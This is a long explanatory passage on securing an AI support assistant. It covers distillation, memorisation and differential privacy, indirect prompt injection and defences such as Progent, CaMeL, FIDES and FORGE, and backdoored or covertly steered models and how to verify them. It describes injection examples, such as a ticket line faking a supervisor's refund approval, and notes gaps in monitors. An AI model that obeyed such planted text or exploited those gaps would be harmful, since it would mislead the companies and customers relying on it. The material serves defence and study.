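Query limits are the obvious control, but OWASP says they slow an attack rather than prevent it. In its example, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about seven days at one query per minute, which assumes the attacker has only one account. Alibaba's campaign, by Anthropic's count, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of at most about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds, so a limit of one query per minute would hardly have slowed it. At that limit, 3,500 accounts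 could send OWASP's 10,000 queries in three minutes.

OWASP also recommends a cap on total use across all accounts. This suits the support company, which knows how many employees it has and roughly how many emails they write. A provider with millions of customers has no such baseline, and a tight total cap would shut out legitimate users. Account bans can be evaded. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The agencies add that the campaigns spread requests over several providers and resellers, so each one has records of only part of the activity. The agencies recommend that providers share what they find.

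More targeted defences seem to do better. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. The methods mainly protect Claude's reasoning transcripts, the text the model writes before its answer, which distillers value most. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, they include restrictions on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage classifier for extraction attempts, and bans and usage caps for persistent offenders. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue as a result. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports the company's false alarm figure as less than 0.1%.

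The reduction is hard to verify from outside. A provider can count only the distillers it has identified, so the count would also fall if distillers learned to make their traffic look like ordinary use. The remainder could still be large. If the same percentages applied to Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, 1.5 million to 15 million would remain, and Anthropic's own research found that distillation can work with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

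The agencies also advise providers to alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists shallower reasoning, inconsistent style and an unannounced switch to a weaker model among the options. This makes the copied data less valuable, but it is worrying for deployers. The agencies list round-the-clock use without idle periods as a warning sign, and a busy support desk with night shifts fits that description. If the provider wrongly flagged the support company, its assistant would get worse without anyone at the company knowing why.

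### Keeping the tickets out of the weights

A model can't repeat a complaint that was never in its training data or context. The company should therefore first ask what it wanted from the tickets, which was knowledge of its products and a house style. Product manuals contain much of that knowledge, and staff could show the style by writing a few hundred example replies about invented customers. This takes some weeks and leaves out the unusual cases found only in real tickets.

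Removing names from the real tickets takes less work but protects less, because a description can identify someone without a name. The developers of Gemma, Google's family of open models, filtered some personal and other sensitive data out of the training text. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) still found detectable memorisation in every version of Gemma trained in the ordinary way. The test covered training text in general, so it shows that models can still memorise text after filtering, but not how much personal data got through.

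Removing duplicates from the training set makes memorisation less likely. Support tickets contain many duplicates, because each email in a thread usually quotes the earlier ones. If Mr Lind and an employee exchanged ten emails, the training set may contain his first message ten times. Software can easily strip quoted text and exact copies, but it will miss a complaint that he repeated in different words. A model can still memorise a passage that occurs only once.

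Companies that need to train on real records can train a separate model for each audience, or a separate adapter, which is a small set of extra weights added to a shared base model. The enforcement layer selects the adapter based on the employee's identity, and anyone who can query an adapter must have permission to read everything in its training set. This restores access control for large groups. The support company could have one adapter for its British staff and another for its German staff. But it couldn't train one for each of 50,000 customers, so the method doesn't keep Mr Lind's complaint from an employee who handles only Ms Okafor's case. The company also has to retrain when a record moves from one group to another.

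Retrieval avoids most of this. The tickets stay in the database, and when an employee makes a request, the harness checks that employee's current permissions and then fetches the relevant tickets. Once the company deletes a ticket from both the database and the search index, later requests can't retrieve it. Each request takes longer and needs a longer context, and the model may imitate the house style less well. Retrieval also brings back the risk of disclosure from the current context, but the company can at least use records, fields and permissions to control that risk.

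Data can enter training without the deployer choosing to put it there. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed their own users' conversations into Claude and trained models on the answers. Some of those conversations contained names, email addresses and company data. If a provider did this with the support assistant's traffic, customer details could reach the weights of a model the company has never used. A contract can forbid this, but the company would have trouble detecting a breach, which is another reason to send the provider as little data as possible.

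### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence the trained model. The definition compares two training sets, *D* and *D*′, that differ in one record. A training method *M*, which includes some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models. A small ε means that the two training sets produce nearly the same probabilities. The term δ is an allowance for rare failures. It should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records, because a method that published one randomly chosen record in full could otherwise qualify.

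The limit on membership inference follows directly. Suppose an attacker has a test that answers "in the training set" for some models and "not in it" for others. Let *S* be the models for which the answer is "in", let *D* contain Mr Lind's ticket, and let *D*′ be the same set without it. The left side is then the true-positive rate, the chance that the test correctly detects the ticket. The probability on the right is the false-positive rate, the chance of the same answer when the ticket was absent. So

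true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.39. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of members that any attacker can detect is therefore at most about 0.74% plus δ, even with full access to the weights.

Even with this guarantee, an attacker who already thought it 50% likely that Mr Lind's ticket was in the set could become up to 88% sure after an unusually revealing result. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the attacker's true-positive rate could be as high as 74%.

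The differential privacy guarantee also weakens quickly when a secret occurs in more than one record. The definition compares training sets that differ by one record, so comparing a set that contains the secret in ten records with a set that lacks those records takes ten steps. Each step multiplies the bound by e^ε, so with ε = 2, a secret in ten records has the same guarantee as a secret in one record with ε = 20.

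| Records that contain the secret | Effective ε | Highest true-positive rate at 0.1% false positives, ignoring δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.74% |
| 2 | 4 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 40% |
| 4 | 8 | No useful limit |
| 10 | 20 | No useful limit |

The δ term also grows, from 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 0.8% after ten steps. The mathematics no longer rules out the leak of a secret that appears in ten records, though this doesn't mean the secret will leak. The company could set ε to 0.2 for each record, which gives ten records a combined ε of 2 but requires much more noise. Or it could treat all of a customer's tickets as one record, which would cover Mr Lind's ten emails but not a shared door code that ten different customers had mentioned.

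The privacy unit, meaning what counts as one record, is thus as important as ε. VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, has ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a unit of one 1,024-token sequence. Sinha and colleagues say that repeated sequences count as separate units. Their data mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and a long document could span several units. The guarantee for a whole document or person can therefore be much weaker than the guarantee for one unit.

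Sinha and colleagues trained VaultGemma with the standard method for private training. For each training example, the software computes the change the example would make to the weights and shrinks it if it exceeds a fixed size. It then sums the changes from a batch, adds random noise, and updates the weights. Large batches help because the same noise is spread over more examples. VaultGemma's training used batches averaging 517,989 examples and ran for 100,000 updates on 2,048 specialised chips.

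The privacy had a clear cost in ability. These are some of the benchmark scores that Sinha and colleagues report, alongside those of two models trained without differential privacy:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma (1 billion) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
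| SIQA, social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma's developers compare its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Some of its gap to Gemma 3 comes from its use of Gemma 2's older architecture and training recipe rather than from the privacy method. The large loss on general knowledge makes sense, because limiting what a model learns from each text also keeps it from learning facts that few texts mention.

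To test for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even allowing for small differences. If the samples were independent, this is compatible with a rate of up to about three in a million. The test also wouldn't detect a passage the model reproduced in other words, although the formal guarantee covers that too.

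The support company would apply differential privacy only to its fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues warn that this leaves the original training data exposed, and that calling such a model "private" creates a false sense of security. The objection is less serious if the company only wants to protect its own tickets and they weren't also in the provider's data. The small number of tickets is a harder problem. With 50,000 tickets, a batch can be at most about a tenth the size of VaultGemma's, so the noise distorts each update more. Fine-tuning helps by needing far fewer updates, but the company would have to train an assistant to find out whether it would still be useful.

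### Unlearning and output filters

Suppose Mr Lind asks the company to delete his data after the model has learned from it. Unlearning means trying to change a trained model so that it behaves as if a record had never been in the training set. The dependable way is to start again from the base model and repeat the fine-tuning without his tickets. This is feasible for a small fine-tuned model but usually not for the provider's original training. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation. It splits the data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them.

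Approximate methods instead train the existing model further until it stops producing the unwanted text. They are much faster, but a successful test shows only that the text didn't appear in response to the prompts tried. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused to recite a novel at first, but Ahmed and colleagues later recovered nearly all of it. Sinha and colleagues note that private fine-tuning doesn't erase what a model memorised earlier. A company that uses an approximate method should therefore keep treating the weights as if they contained the record. It should also delete old copies of the model, since anyone who has one can extract the record from it or compare it with the new model to find out what changed.

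An output filter checks the replies for ticket text and doesn't change the weights. If it has the tickets to compare against, it can reliably catch long exact copies, but it doesn't catch rewording. The exact-copy check is worth doing because it takes little compute. Daphne Ippolito and colleagues argued in 2023 that preventing exact copying gives a false sense of privacy, for much the same reason. A block can also confirm a guess about what a ticket contains, as it could with a guessed email address. To keep blocking Mr Lind's complaint after he has asked for its deletion, the filter needs some stored form of the complaint, which the company may have promised not to keep.

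## Instructions hidden in the material a model reads

Customers write much of what the support assistant reads, and some may write text aimed at the assistant rather than the staff. Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in material, such as a ticket, web page or file, that a model will read while it works for someone else. It is the form of inference manipulation that leaves the weights and software unchanged. A ticket can override the employee's request, just as it can override a rule in the prompt, because the model reads them all in one context.

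Suppose an employee asks the assistant to deal with Ms Okafor's ticket. In one case, the payment record shows that the company owes her £140 for a returned kettle, and the assistant proposes a £140 refund. In another, the company owes her nothing, but her ticket contains a line that looks like a supervisor's note approving a £140 refund. The assistant proposes the same call, with the same tool, customer and amount, and both calls are under the daily cap of £200. A check on the call alone has to treat them alike, because the call does not show whether the decision came from the company's record or from text that the customer wrote.

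A company can look for suspicious text before the model reads it, limit which calls the assistant may make for a given task, or track where each value came from.

### Detecting suspicious text

A detector reads each tool result and removes text that looks like an instruction, or stops the run. It is easy to add, but like other checks on content, it misses some attacks and flags some harmless text. The usual test is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, with attackers' instructions hidden in the tool results. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) reports high rates of both errors for the three detectors it tested on AgentDojo.

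A defence's false alarms can do more harm than the attacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the benchmark's fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro with no defence. The PIGuard detector cut this to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks adapted to the defence succeed more often than fixed ones. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites a study in which adapted attacks got past twelve recent defences.

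AgentDojo's attack success rates also depend heavily on the model and the set-up. *AgentDojo* (2024) reports that 47.7% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded. Two later papers report 39.9% and 25.2% for the same model with no defence, so a success rate measured with a defence means little without the undefended rate from the same test. Newer models may resist the standard attack without a defence. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports no successful attacks in 20 trials on each of two current models, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 14%. The models still proposed some calls that the attacker wanted, and the gateway under test blocked seven of them.

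### Restricting the calls for one task

Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, leaves the text alone and limits what the agent can do after reading it. Suppose the employee asks only for an email to Ms Okafor that summarises her open refund. Progent would work roughly like this:

1. Before the assistant reads anything else, a language model turns the request into rules. They allow the assistant to read Ms Okafor's record and to send email. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.
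2. The assistant reads the record, and the rule-writing model proposes to restrict email to the address in it.
3. A solver, a program that decides logical questions exactly, compares the old and new rules. The new ones allow fewer calls, so they take effect at once.
4. Text hidden in the ticket leads the rule-writing model to propose adding the refund tool. The solver finds that this would allow new calls, so the change waits for approval.

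If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, an automatic change to *P*′ must satisfy

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The agent's permissions can therefore only shrink unless somebody approves an expansion, even if hidden text has completely misled the model that writes the rules. But a change that shrinks permissions can still do harm. If the first policy allows email to any address, a change that restricts it to the wrong address takes effect automatically, so the first policy has to be tight.

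On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% and largely preserved the completion rate for ordinary tasks. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in this test to imitate a careless user, so the result shows how well a model can write the rules but is little evidence about the approval step. The rate fell to zero with a human reviewer, but Shi and colleagues assumed the reviewer would never approve a malicious address. Only 6% of the changes needed approval, so a reviewer should have time to look at each one. On a second benchmark, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones.

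*Bounded Agents* (2026), which presents a competing system, later tested Progent's code with hand-written policies and observed no successful attacks. Under attack, the agents completed 59.7% of the banking tasks and 88.5% of the office tasks. The test supports the rules themselves, but people wrote them, so it doesn't confirm that a language model can write them equally well.

Rules must allow whatever the request might need. "Email Ms Okafor a summary" needs no refund tool, but "deal with this ticket" might, and the solver would then have no grounds to block a refund. *AutoDojo* measured this effect on banking tasks, using Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence. Attacks succeeded in 66.7% of cases when the request left the most to the agent, 23.2% in the middle group and 13.9% when it specified everything. Asking staff to name the action and the amount is therefore a simple control, though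 it takes some of the time the assistant was meant to save. Rules that are too narrow can also block legitimate work. In *aiAuthZ*, a strict list of payees cut task completion from 100% to 80% by blocking one legitimate payment to a new payee, which suggests that the sample had only about five different tasks.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates control flow from data flow. Control flow is the choice and order of the steps, and data flow is the movement of values between them. For the email to Ms Okafor, the separation works as follows:

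1. A planning model that sees only the employee's request writes a short program: fetch her record and ticket, have them summarised, and send the summary to the address in the record.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the record and the ticket.
3. A second model reads them and writes the summary. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter keeps a note of where each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks whether a value with that origin may go into that call.

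The ticket can't add a refund, because the program has no refund step and the planning model never reads the ticket. The design goes back to Simon Willison's "dual LLM" pattern of 2023. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, quote another source's figure that CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the programs use a subset of Python, whose flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove in advance where information will flow.

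A fixed plan works badly when the next step depends on what the text contains. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planner decide as it goes but uses labels to control what the planner sees. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces such labels to Dorothy Denning's 1976 work. Text derived from several sources is untrusted if any source is, and only people who may read every source may read the result. If Ms Okafor's record may go to her and the staff, and Mr Lind's to him and the staff, a text based on both may go only to the staff.

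FIDES applies the labels in four steps:

1. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it under a name such as "ticket text 1" and shows the planner only the name.
2. The planner can pass the named value to another tool without reading it, or have a separate model without tools answer a question about it.
3. If the planner needs the answer to choose its next step, it can ask for a restricted form, such as yes or no. It can also open the full text, but its context then becomes untrusted.
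4. Before each call, FIDES checks the labels. An action such as a payment requires a trusted context, and a message may go only to people who may read all its sources.

A yes-or-no answer cannot carry new instructions, so Costa and colleagues suggest that policies could accept it in a trusted context. That is reasonable when the question is whether the ticket mentions a kettle, but unsafe when it is whether a supervisor approved the refund, because the person who wrote the ticket then chooses the answer that the refund depends on.

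In the AgentDojo tests, an ordinary GPT-4o agent fell for 152 injections, and FIDES with its label checks fell for none. Costa and colleagues had labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This is a clean test of the mechanism, but a company has to label its data without knowing which fields attackers will use. The checks also stopped a lot of ordinary work. These are the shares of tasks completed without an attack:

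| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues stress that FIDES scores about eight percentage points higher on average than the ordinary agent under the same checks. It scores about 34 points lower than the agent with no checks, though the gap narrows to about 23 points with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. Better models may close part of the remaining gap, but part of it is deliberate, because several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says. In both the banking and the Slack sets, more than 40% of the tasks depend on the data in this way.

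### A monitor that assumes nothing about the model

CaMeL and FIDES change how the agent plans. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, leave the agent as it is and assume that it may attempt anything, for any reason. Their monitor, FORGE, records each message, tool call and result as an event and links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. An event counts as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, so taint passes along chains of any length. A second rule tracks sensitive data in the same way. A typical policy blocks any message to an outsider that is both tainted and based on sensitive data.

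The guarantee requires complete mediation and a correct record of the facts and links. FORGE assumes that a model's output depends on everything in its context, which is safe but crude. Once the support assistant has read a ticket, all its later output counts as tainted. Customers write the tickets, so a rule against tainted refunds would block nearly every refund.

Palumbo and colleagues therefore wrote a finer policy, which checks whether the user asked for the effect and whether the target comes from an acceptable source. For the support company, this policy could allow a refund only if the employee asked for one and the amount came from the payment database. The researchers compared their policy with FIDES's policy on AgentDojo's own GPT-4o agent. In all four rows below, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

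| Further control | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| A model selects the tools in advance | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| FIDES's policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| FORGE's finer policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

This confirms that label checks stop the benchmark's attacks even when a different team applies them. The agent lacked FIDES's planner, which hides untrusted text, so this was not a fair test of FIDES as a whole. Costa and colleagues also got poor results when they put label checks on an ordinary agent. The finer policy's advantage is plausible, but the policy's own designers ran the comparison.

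The monitor adds little delay. In simulated airline customer service with no attacker, Palumbo and colleagues found that it typically took under a millisecond per decision. Average task success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% with the monitor, although one model did slightly worse. The average rose because the agent often corrected itself after a denial that came with an explanation.

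### What a formal guarantee compares

"Provably secure" is an incomplete claim until it names the thing the agent is as secure as. Noninterference, which compares runs with different secrets, is too strict for an assistant whose job includes telling people things. Dongol proposes a comparison with a reference agent instead. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if hidden instructions let an attacker learn nothing that the attacker couldn't also have learned from the reference agent. For any two values *s* and *s*′ of the user's data:

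if view_agent(*s*, *x*) ≠ view_agent(*s*′, *x*) for some text *x*, then view_reference(*s*, *x*′) ≠ view_reference(*s*′, *x*′) for some text *x*′

In one of Dongol's examples, an assistant may send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An email that is not a meeting request contains an instruction to send the calendar, and the assistant obeys. Under the definition, this is not a leak, because a genuine request would have made the assistant send the same calendar. If the instruction also gets the assistant to include a password-reset code, that is a leak, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

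Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that an agent with a fixed plan is relatively secure if, before the model first reads any hidden text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that such text could cause the model to misuse. The proof leaves out timing, and it assumes that each hidden instruction causes a single tool call and that the model's choice of when to obey doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers. Under this rule, the support assistant couldn't send email after reading a ticket, so it couldn't do its job. It could still send email if an employee approved the exact text and address of each message, although an observer who can time the messages may still learn something.

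The definition doesn't require a monitor to be useful, so one that refuses every call satisfies it. It also covers only leaks, and paying Ms Okafor £140 that the company doesn't owe reveals no secret. Dongol places such hijacking outside the theory.

### False text that breaks no rule

Suppose the instructions in the ticket require nothing that a policy forbids, but cause the assistant to write that Ms Okafor accepted £40 in full settlement, when the company owes her £140. The employee asked for a summary, and the assistant sends one to the right address. CaMeL's plan runs as written. The second model reads the ticket, as it was supposed to, but returns a false summary. Progent allows the email because the tool and the recipient match the rules.

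Costa and colleagues give almost the same example, in which an email gets the separate model to return an empty summary. They note that FIDES could prevent this by also requiring the message's content to be trusted. But then the assistant could never send a summary of anything a customer wrote. FIDES's count of zero successful injections leaves out attacks that changed only the text, such as one that made the agent praise a particular destination. FIDES keeps the untrusted label on such text, so the company could at least show employees which sentences are based on what a customer wrote. In Palumbo and colleagues' test, the attacks that still worked changed only the agent's final reply, which the monitor didn't check. Adding an enforcement point there would help only if its rule could recognise a false statement.

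Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They argue that anyone who controls the hotel's information could falsify it, and that even a person couldn't tell it was false. That is right about a false review, which affects only what the agent believes about one hotel. But an instruction hidden in the review can make the agent disregard all the other hotels. In either case, the user ends up in the wrong hotel, and an exact record of where each value came from doesn't prevent it.

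### Checking a value against an independent source

The company can check whether a value agrees with data the attacker can't alter. ConfGuard does this for industrial maintenance, where an agent reads sensor data and manuals and then orders repairs. Arunkumar and colleagues describe a work order that lists a healthy machine as having three cycles of use left. The agent is allowed to call the tool and the value comes from a trusted source, but the value is wrong and acting on it is expensive.

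The first check uses the fact that wear doesn't reverse. If an engine had 60 cycles left ten cycles ago, it should have about 50 now. An estimate of 90 is impossible, and an estimate of 3 has fallen too fast. ConfGuard takes the last few accepted estimates, subtracts the cycles run since each one, and compares the median of the results with the new estimate. It never adds a rejected estimate to this history, so an attack it detects can't shift the baseline.

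The second check guards against hidden text in manuals. A fixed rule calculates the repair's urgency from the sensor data alone, which the manuals can't influence, and ConfGuard rejects the agent's order if the urgency in it differs. The agent gets one more attempt before a person takes over.

On 10,196 test samples of engine data, the first check reduced Arunkumar and colleagues' measure of what an undetected attacker could achieve from 0.529 to 0.046 on healthy engines, and from 0.151 to zero on failing ones. It sent 2.7% of the clean samples to a person, against a target of at most 5%. When they calibrated the alarm threshold on individual samples instead of whole engine histories, one version of the monitor escalated 14% of the clean samples. For a 5% target, their method needs at least 19 complete histories without attacks, and these must resemble the histories of the machines in use.

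In tests of ConfGuard, hidden text never changed the urgency of a work order, but it succeeded 29% of the time against a model protected only by a prompt. ConfGuard's design guarantees this result because a fixed rule has the final say, which means the agent no longer really decides the urgency. The agent still fills in the other fields of the work order, and Arunkumar and colleagues built attacks on those fields that ConfGuard does not stop. An attacker who can't change a decision may also deliberately trigger escalations to waste staff time.

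The support company can check claims against its payment database, which customers can't edit, rather than against laws of wear. The refund tool can look up what Ms Okafor paid and what the company has already returned, and refuse to pay more than the difference. Software can also compare every sum and date in the summary with her record, which would catch the false £40 settlement. Neither check can establish whether the kettle was broken when it arrived. The only account of that is in the ticket, so the company has to ask for a photograph, send someone to look, or accept that it will sometimes pay for a kettle that worked.

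## Altered weights and serving software

A hostile ticket at least leaves text that the company can find afterwards. The second form of inference manipulation may leave none, because it changes the model or the software that runs it. Either the model that answers is not the one the company approved, or the approved model has a hidden behaviour of its own. Suppose the assistant again writes to Ms Okafor about £40 instead of £140, but this time her ticket is harmless. Any of six changes could be the cause:

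| Change | Who could cause it | What a layer outside observes |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data: examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour | Anyone whose text gets into the training set, or a contractor who prepares it | Normal outputs, except when the input contains a particular trigger |
| Changed weights | Someone who can write to the model files at the supplier or the provider | The same, or a general decline in quality |
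| Silent substitution or compression: a cheaper model, or the same weights stored less precisely | The provider or a reseller, to save money | The usual model name, perhaps with more mistakes |
| Altered template or sampling settings: how the software lays out text for the model, and how it picks tokens from the model's probabilities | The provider's engineers, an intruder or a faulty update | Odd wording, malformed tool calls or nothing unusual |
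| Steering: changes to the activations or token probabilities during inference | Whoever controls the serving software | A tendency that appears only across many outputs |
| Hardware fault | A defective or ageing chip, or sometimes an attacker who shares the machine | An occasional wrong answer that nobody can reproduce |

Some of these changes happen without an attacker. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that kept its servers from picking the most likely tokens. For weeks, some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. The paper also cites tests of companies that served the open model Kimi K2, in which some vendors' tool calls were only 61–72% similar to those of a reference version. Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported in 2021 that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines made errors without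 any warning. A filter could catch stray Thai characters in an English email, but a well-formed tool call with the wrong amount looks the same as a correct one.

### Why outputs don't identify the cause

Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves that two systems with different internals can produce exactly the same outputs. For a given context, a model assigns a probability *P*(*w*) to each possible next token *w*. Serving software can add a number to each token's score before it picks one. To turn *P* into any other set of probabilities *Q*, it adds

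log(*Q*(*w*) / *P*(*w*))

to the score of each token. This works as long as the model gives some probability to every token that *Q* needs.

Suppose the assistant's next word about a claim has an 80% chance of being "refused" and a 20% chance of being "approved". If the software adds about 1.50 to the score for "approved" and subtracts about 2.08 from the score for "refused", the probabilities become 90% for "approved" and 10% for "refused". Someone could also retrain the model to produce these new probabilities by itself. The company could take more samples to measure the 90% more precisely, but it couldn't use them to determine which of the two changes had been made. Hidden instructions or retrieved documents could have a similar effect.

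The proof covers one context at a time. A steering rule that imitated a retrained model on every possible ticket might need as much computation as that model, so timing or odd exceptions could reveal it. Camargo accepts that timing, token probabilities or a reference copy can narrow down the cause, and doesn't claim that any major provider secretly steers its models. But the distinction matters for repairs, because replacing the weights won't fix a fault in the sampling settings.

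### Signatures, provenance and attestation

A digital signature is the cheapest control but provides the least assurance. When the company approves a model, software computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. A hash is a short number that in practice changes if anything in the file does. The server recomputes the hashes before it loads the model and does not start if any of them differ. Matching hashes show that the files have not changed since they were signed. OWASP's *Development-time threats* warns that signing the weights alone is not enough. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, the configuration and the code that runs the model can all change its behaviour. The template and the sampling settings can too, so they should also be signed.

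A provenance record shows where a model's files came from, including the base model, its supplier, the datasets, the fine-tuning steps and the people who had access. If a supplier later admits that one of its datasets contained poisoned text, the company can look up which of its models were trained on that dataset. OWASP lists false claims, missing information and compromised suppliers among the limits of these records. OWASP also recommends that different people write, review and deploy the instructions and training feedback that shape an agent.

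Neither control shows what a distant server is running. Remote attestation does, using a protected part of the processor that hashes the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip. Camargo proposes a report of the form

*R* = Sign(*H*(weights), *H*(steering rules), *H*(sampling settings), *H*(serving code), time)

where *H* stands for a hash. The support company would compare each hash with the approved value and send Ms Okafor's record only if they all match. A report is no evidence about anything it leaves out, so hidden instructions and templates need hashes too. The company also has to check that its encrypted connection ends inside the machine that produced the report. The delay seems tolerable: in a 2024 benchmark of Nvidia's H100 chips, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that running models in this protected mode slowed most typical requests by less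 than 10%.

Attestation depends on the key staying in the chip. In 2025, Jalen Chuang and colleagues demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that recovers attestation keys from recent Intel processors using physical access to the server and fairly cheap equipment. Anyone with such a key can sign a valid-looking report for a machine that runs something else. Attestation is therefore good evidence that an intruder with only network access has not tampered with the machine, but much weaker evidence that the provider or its data-centre staff have not, and they are the people a customer might most want to check. A company worried about this can audit who has access to the machines, run the model on its own premises, or test the model's outputs.

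### Checking that an output came from the claimed model

One test for alterations is to run the same input through a trusted copy of the model and compare the results. The comparison has to tolerate rounding errors but still detect a different model. Requiring an exact match fails because chips add and round numbers in varying order. In one study that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 identical runs of a model, with random sampling switched off, produced 80 different outputs.

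Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, compare activations instead of text:

1. While the model writes, the provider records the 128 largest activations in its last layer, once every 32 tokens, and compresses them into 258 bytes.
2. The verifier feeds the complete text through its own copy of the model in a single pass, which is much faster than writing it token by token.
3. The verifier counts how many of the 128 recorded values differ in scale from its own, and rejects the output if more than 38 do. It applies two further limits to smaller differences.

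Across different chips and software, honest runs had at most 28 such differences. Runs with changed instructions had at least 67, and runs with the wrong model had at least 125. TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the limits after seeing these measurements, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems. The wide gap between 28 and 67 is still reassuring.

Ong and colleagues expect the method to have much more difficulty detecting small changes, such as a minor edit to the prompt or a little extra fine-tuning. An attacker who wants to alter only refunds would probably make a change of this kind. A passing result shows only that the claimed model processed the text, not that it generated it.

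Token-DiFR, one of two methods by Karvonen and colleagues, tests the choice of words. The provider and the verifier use the same seed, a number that fixes all the random choices. For each possible token *i*, both compute

*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* · *g*ᵢ

where *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score for the token, *g*ᵢ is a random number derived from the seed, and *T* sets how much randomness counts. The software picks the token with the highest *z*. The verifier then measures how far the provider's token falls below its own first choice. If the verifier's favourite has a *z* of 7.1 and the provider sent a token with 6.9, rounding could explain the gap of 0.2. A gap of 4 would be suspicious. More than 98% of tokens match exactly in honest runs, so the verifier averages the gaps over many tokens.

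The second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations, as TOPLOC does. A zero-knowledge proof instead lets the provider prove mathematically that it did the computation correctly, without revealing the weights.

| Method | Reported result | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | No errors on wrong models, changed instructions or 16-bit arithmetic passed off as 32-bit; only a small margin for 8-bit arithmetic | 0.26 milliseconds and 8 bytes per token |
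| Token-DiFR | Detects weights compressed to 4 bits within 300 tokens; one subtler form of compression takes 1,000–5,000 | No extra work for the provider |
| Activation-DiFR | Detects 4-bit weights within 2 tokens | 25–75% less data than earlier methods of its kind |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The strongest guarantee | About 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters |

For the 4-bit figures, "detects" means a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. At the rate in the last row, the proof for a 200-token email would take about six days.

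Token-DiFR did less well when the verifier and the provider used different chips. For one of the three models, its standard score could not reliably detect a slight change in the randomness setting, although other ways of combining the scores could. Karvonen and colleagues recommend checking tokens in batches of 5,000 to 10,000, which tests each batch as a whole rather than any particular email in it. They haven't tested the method with speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one.

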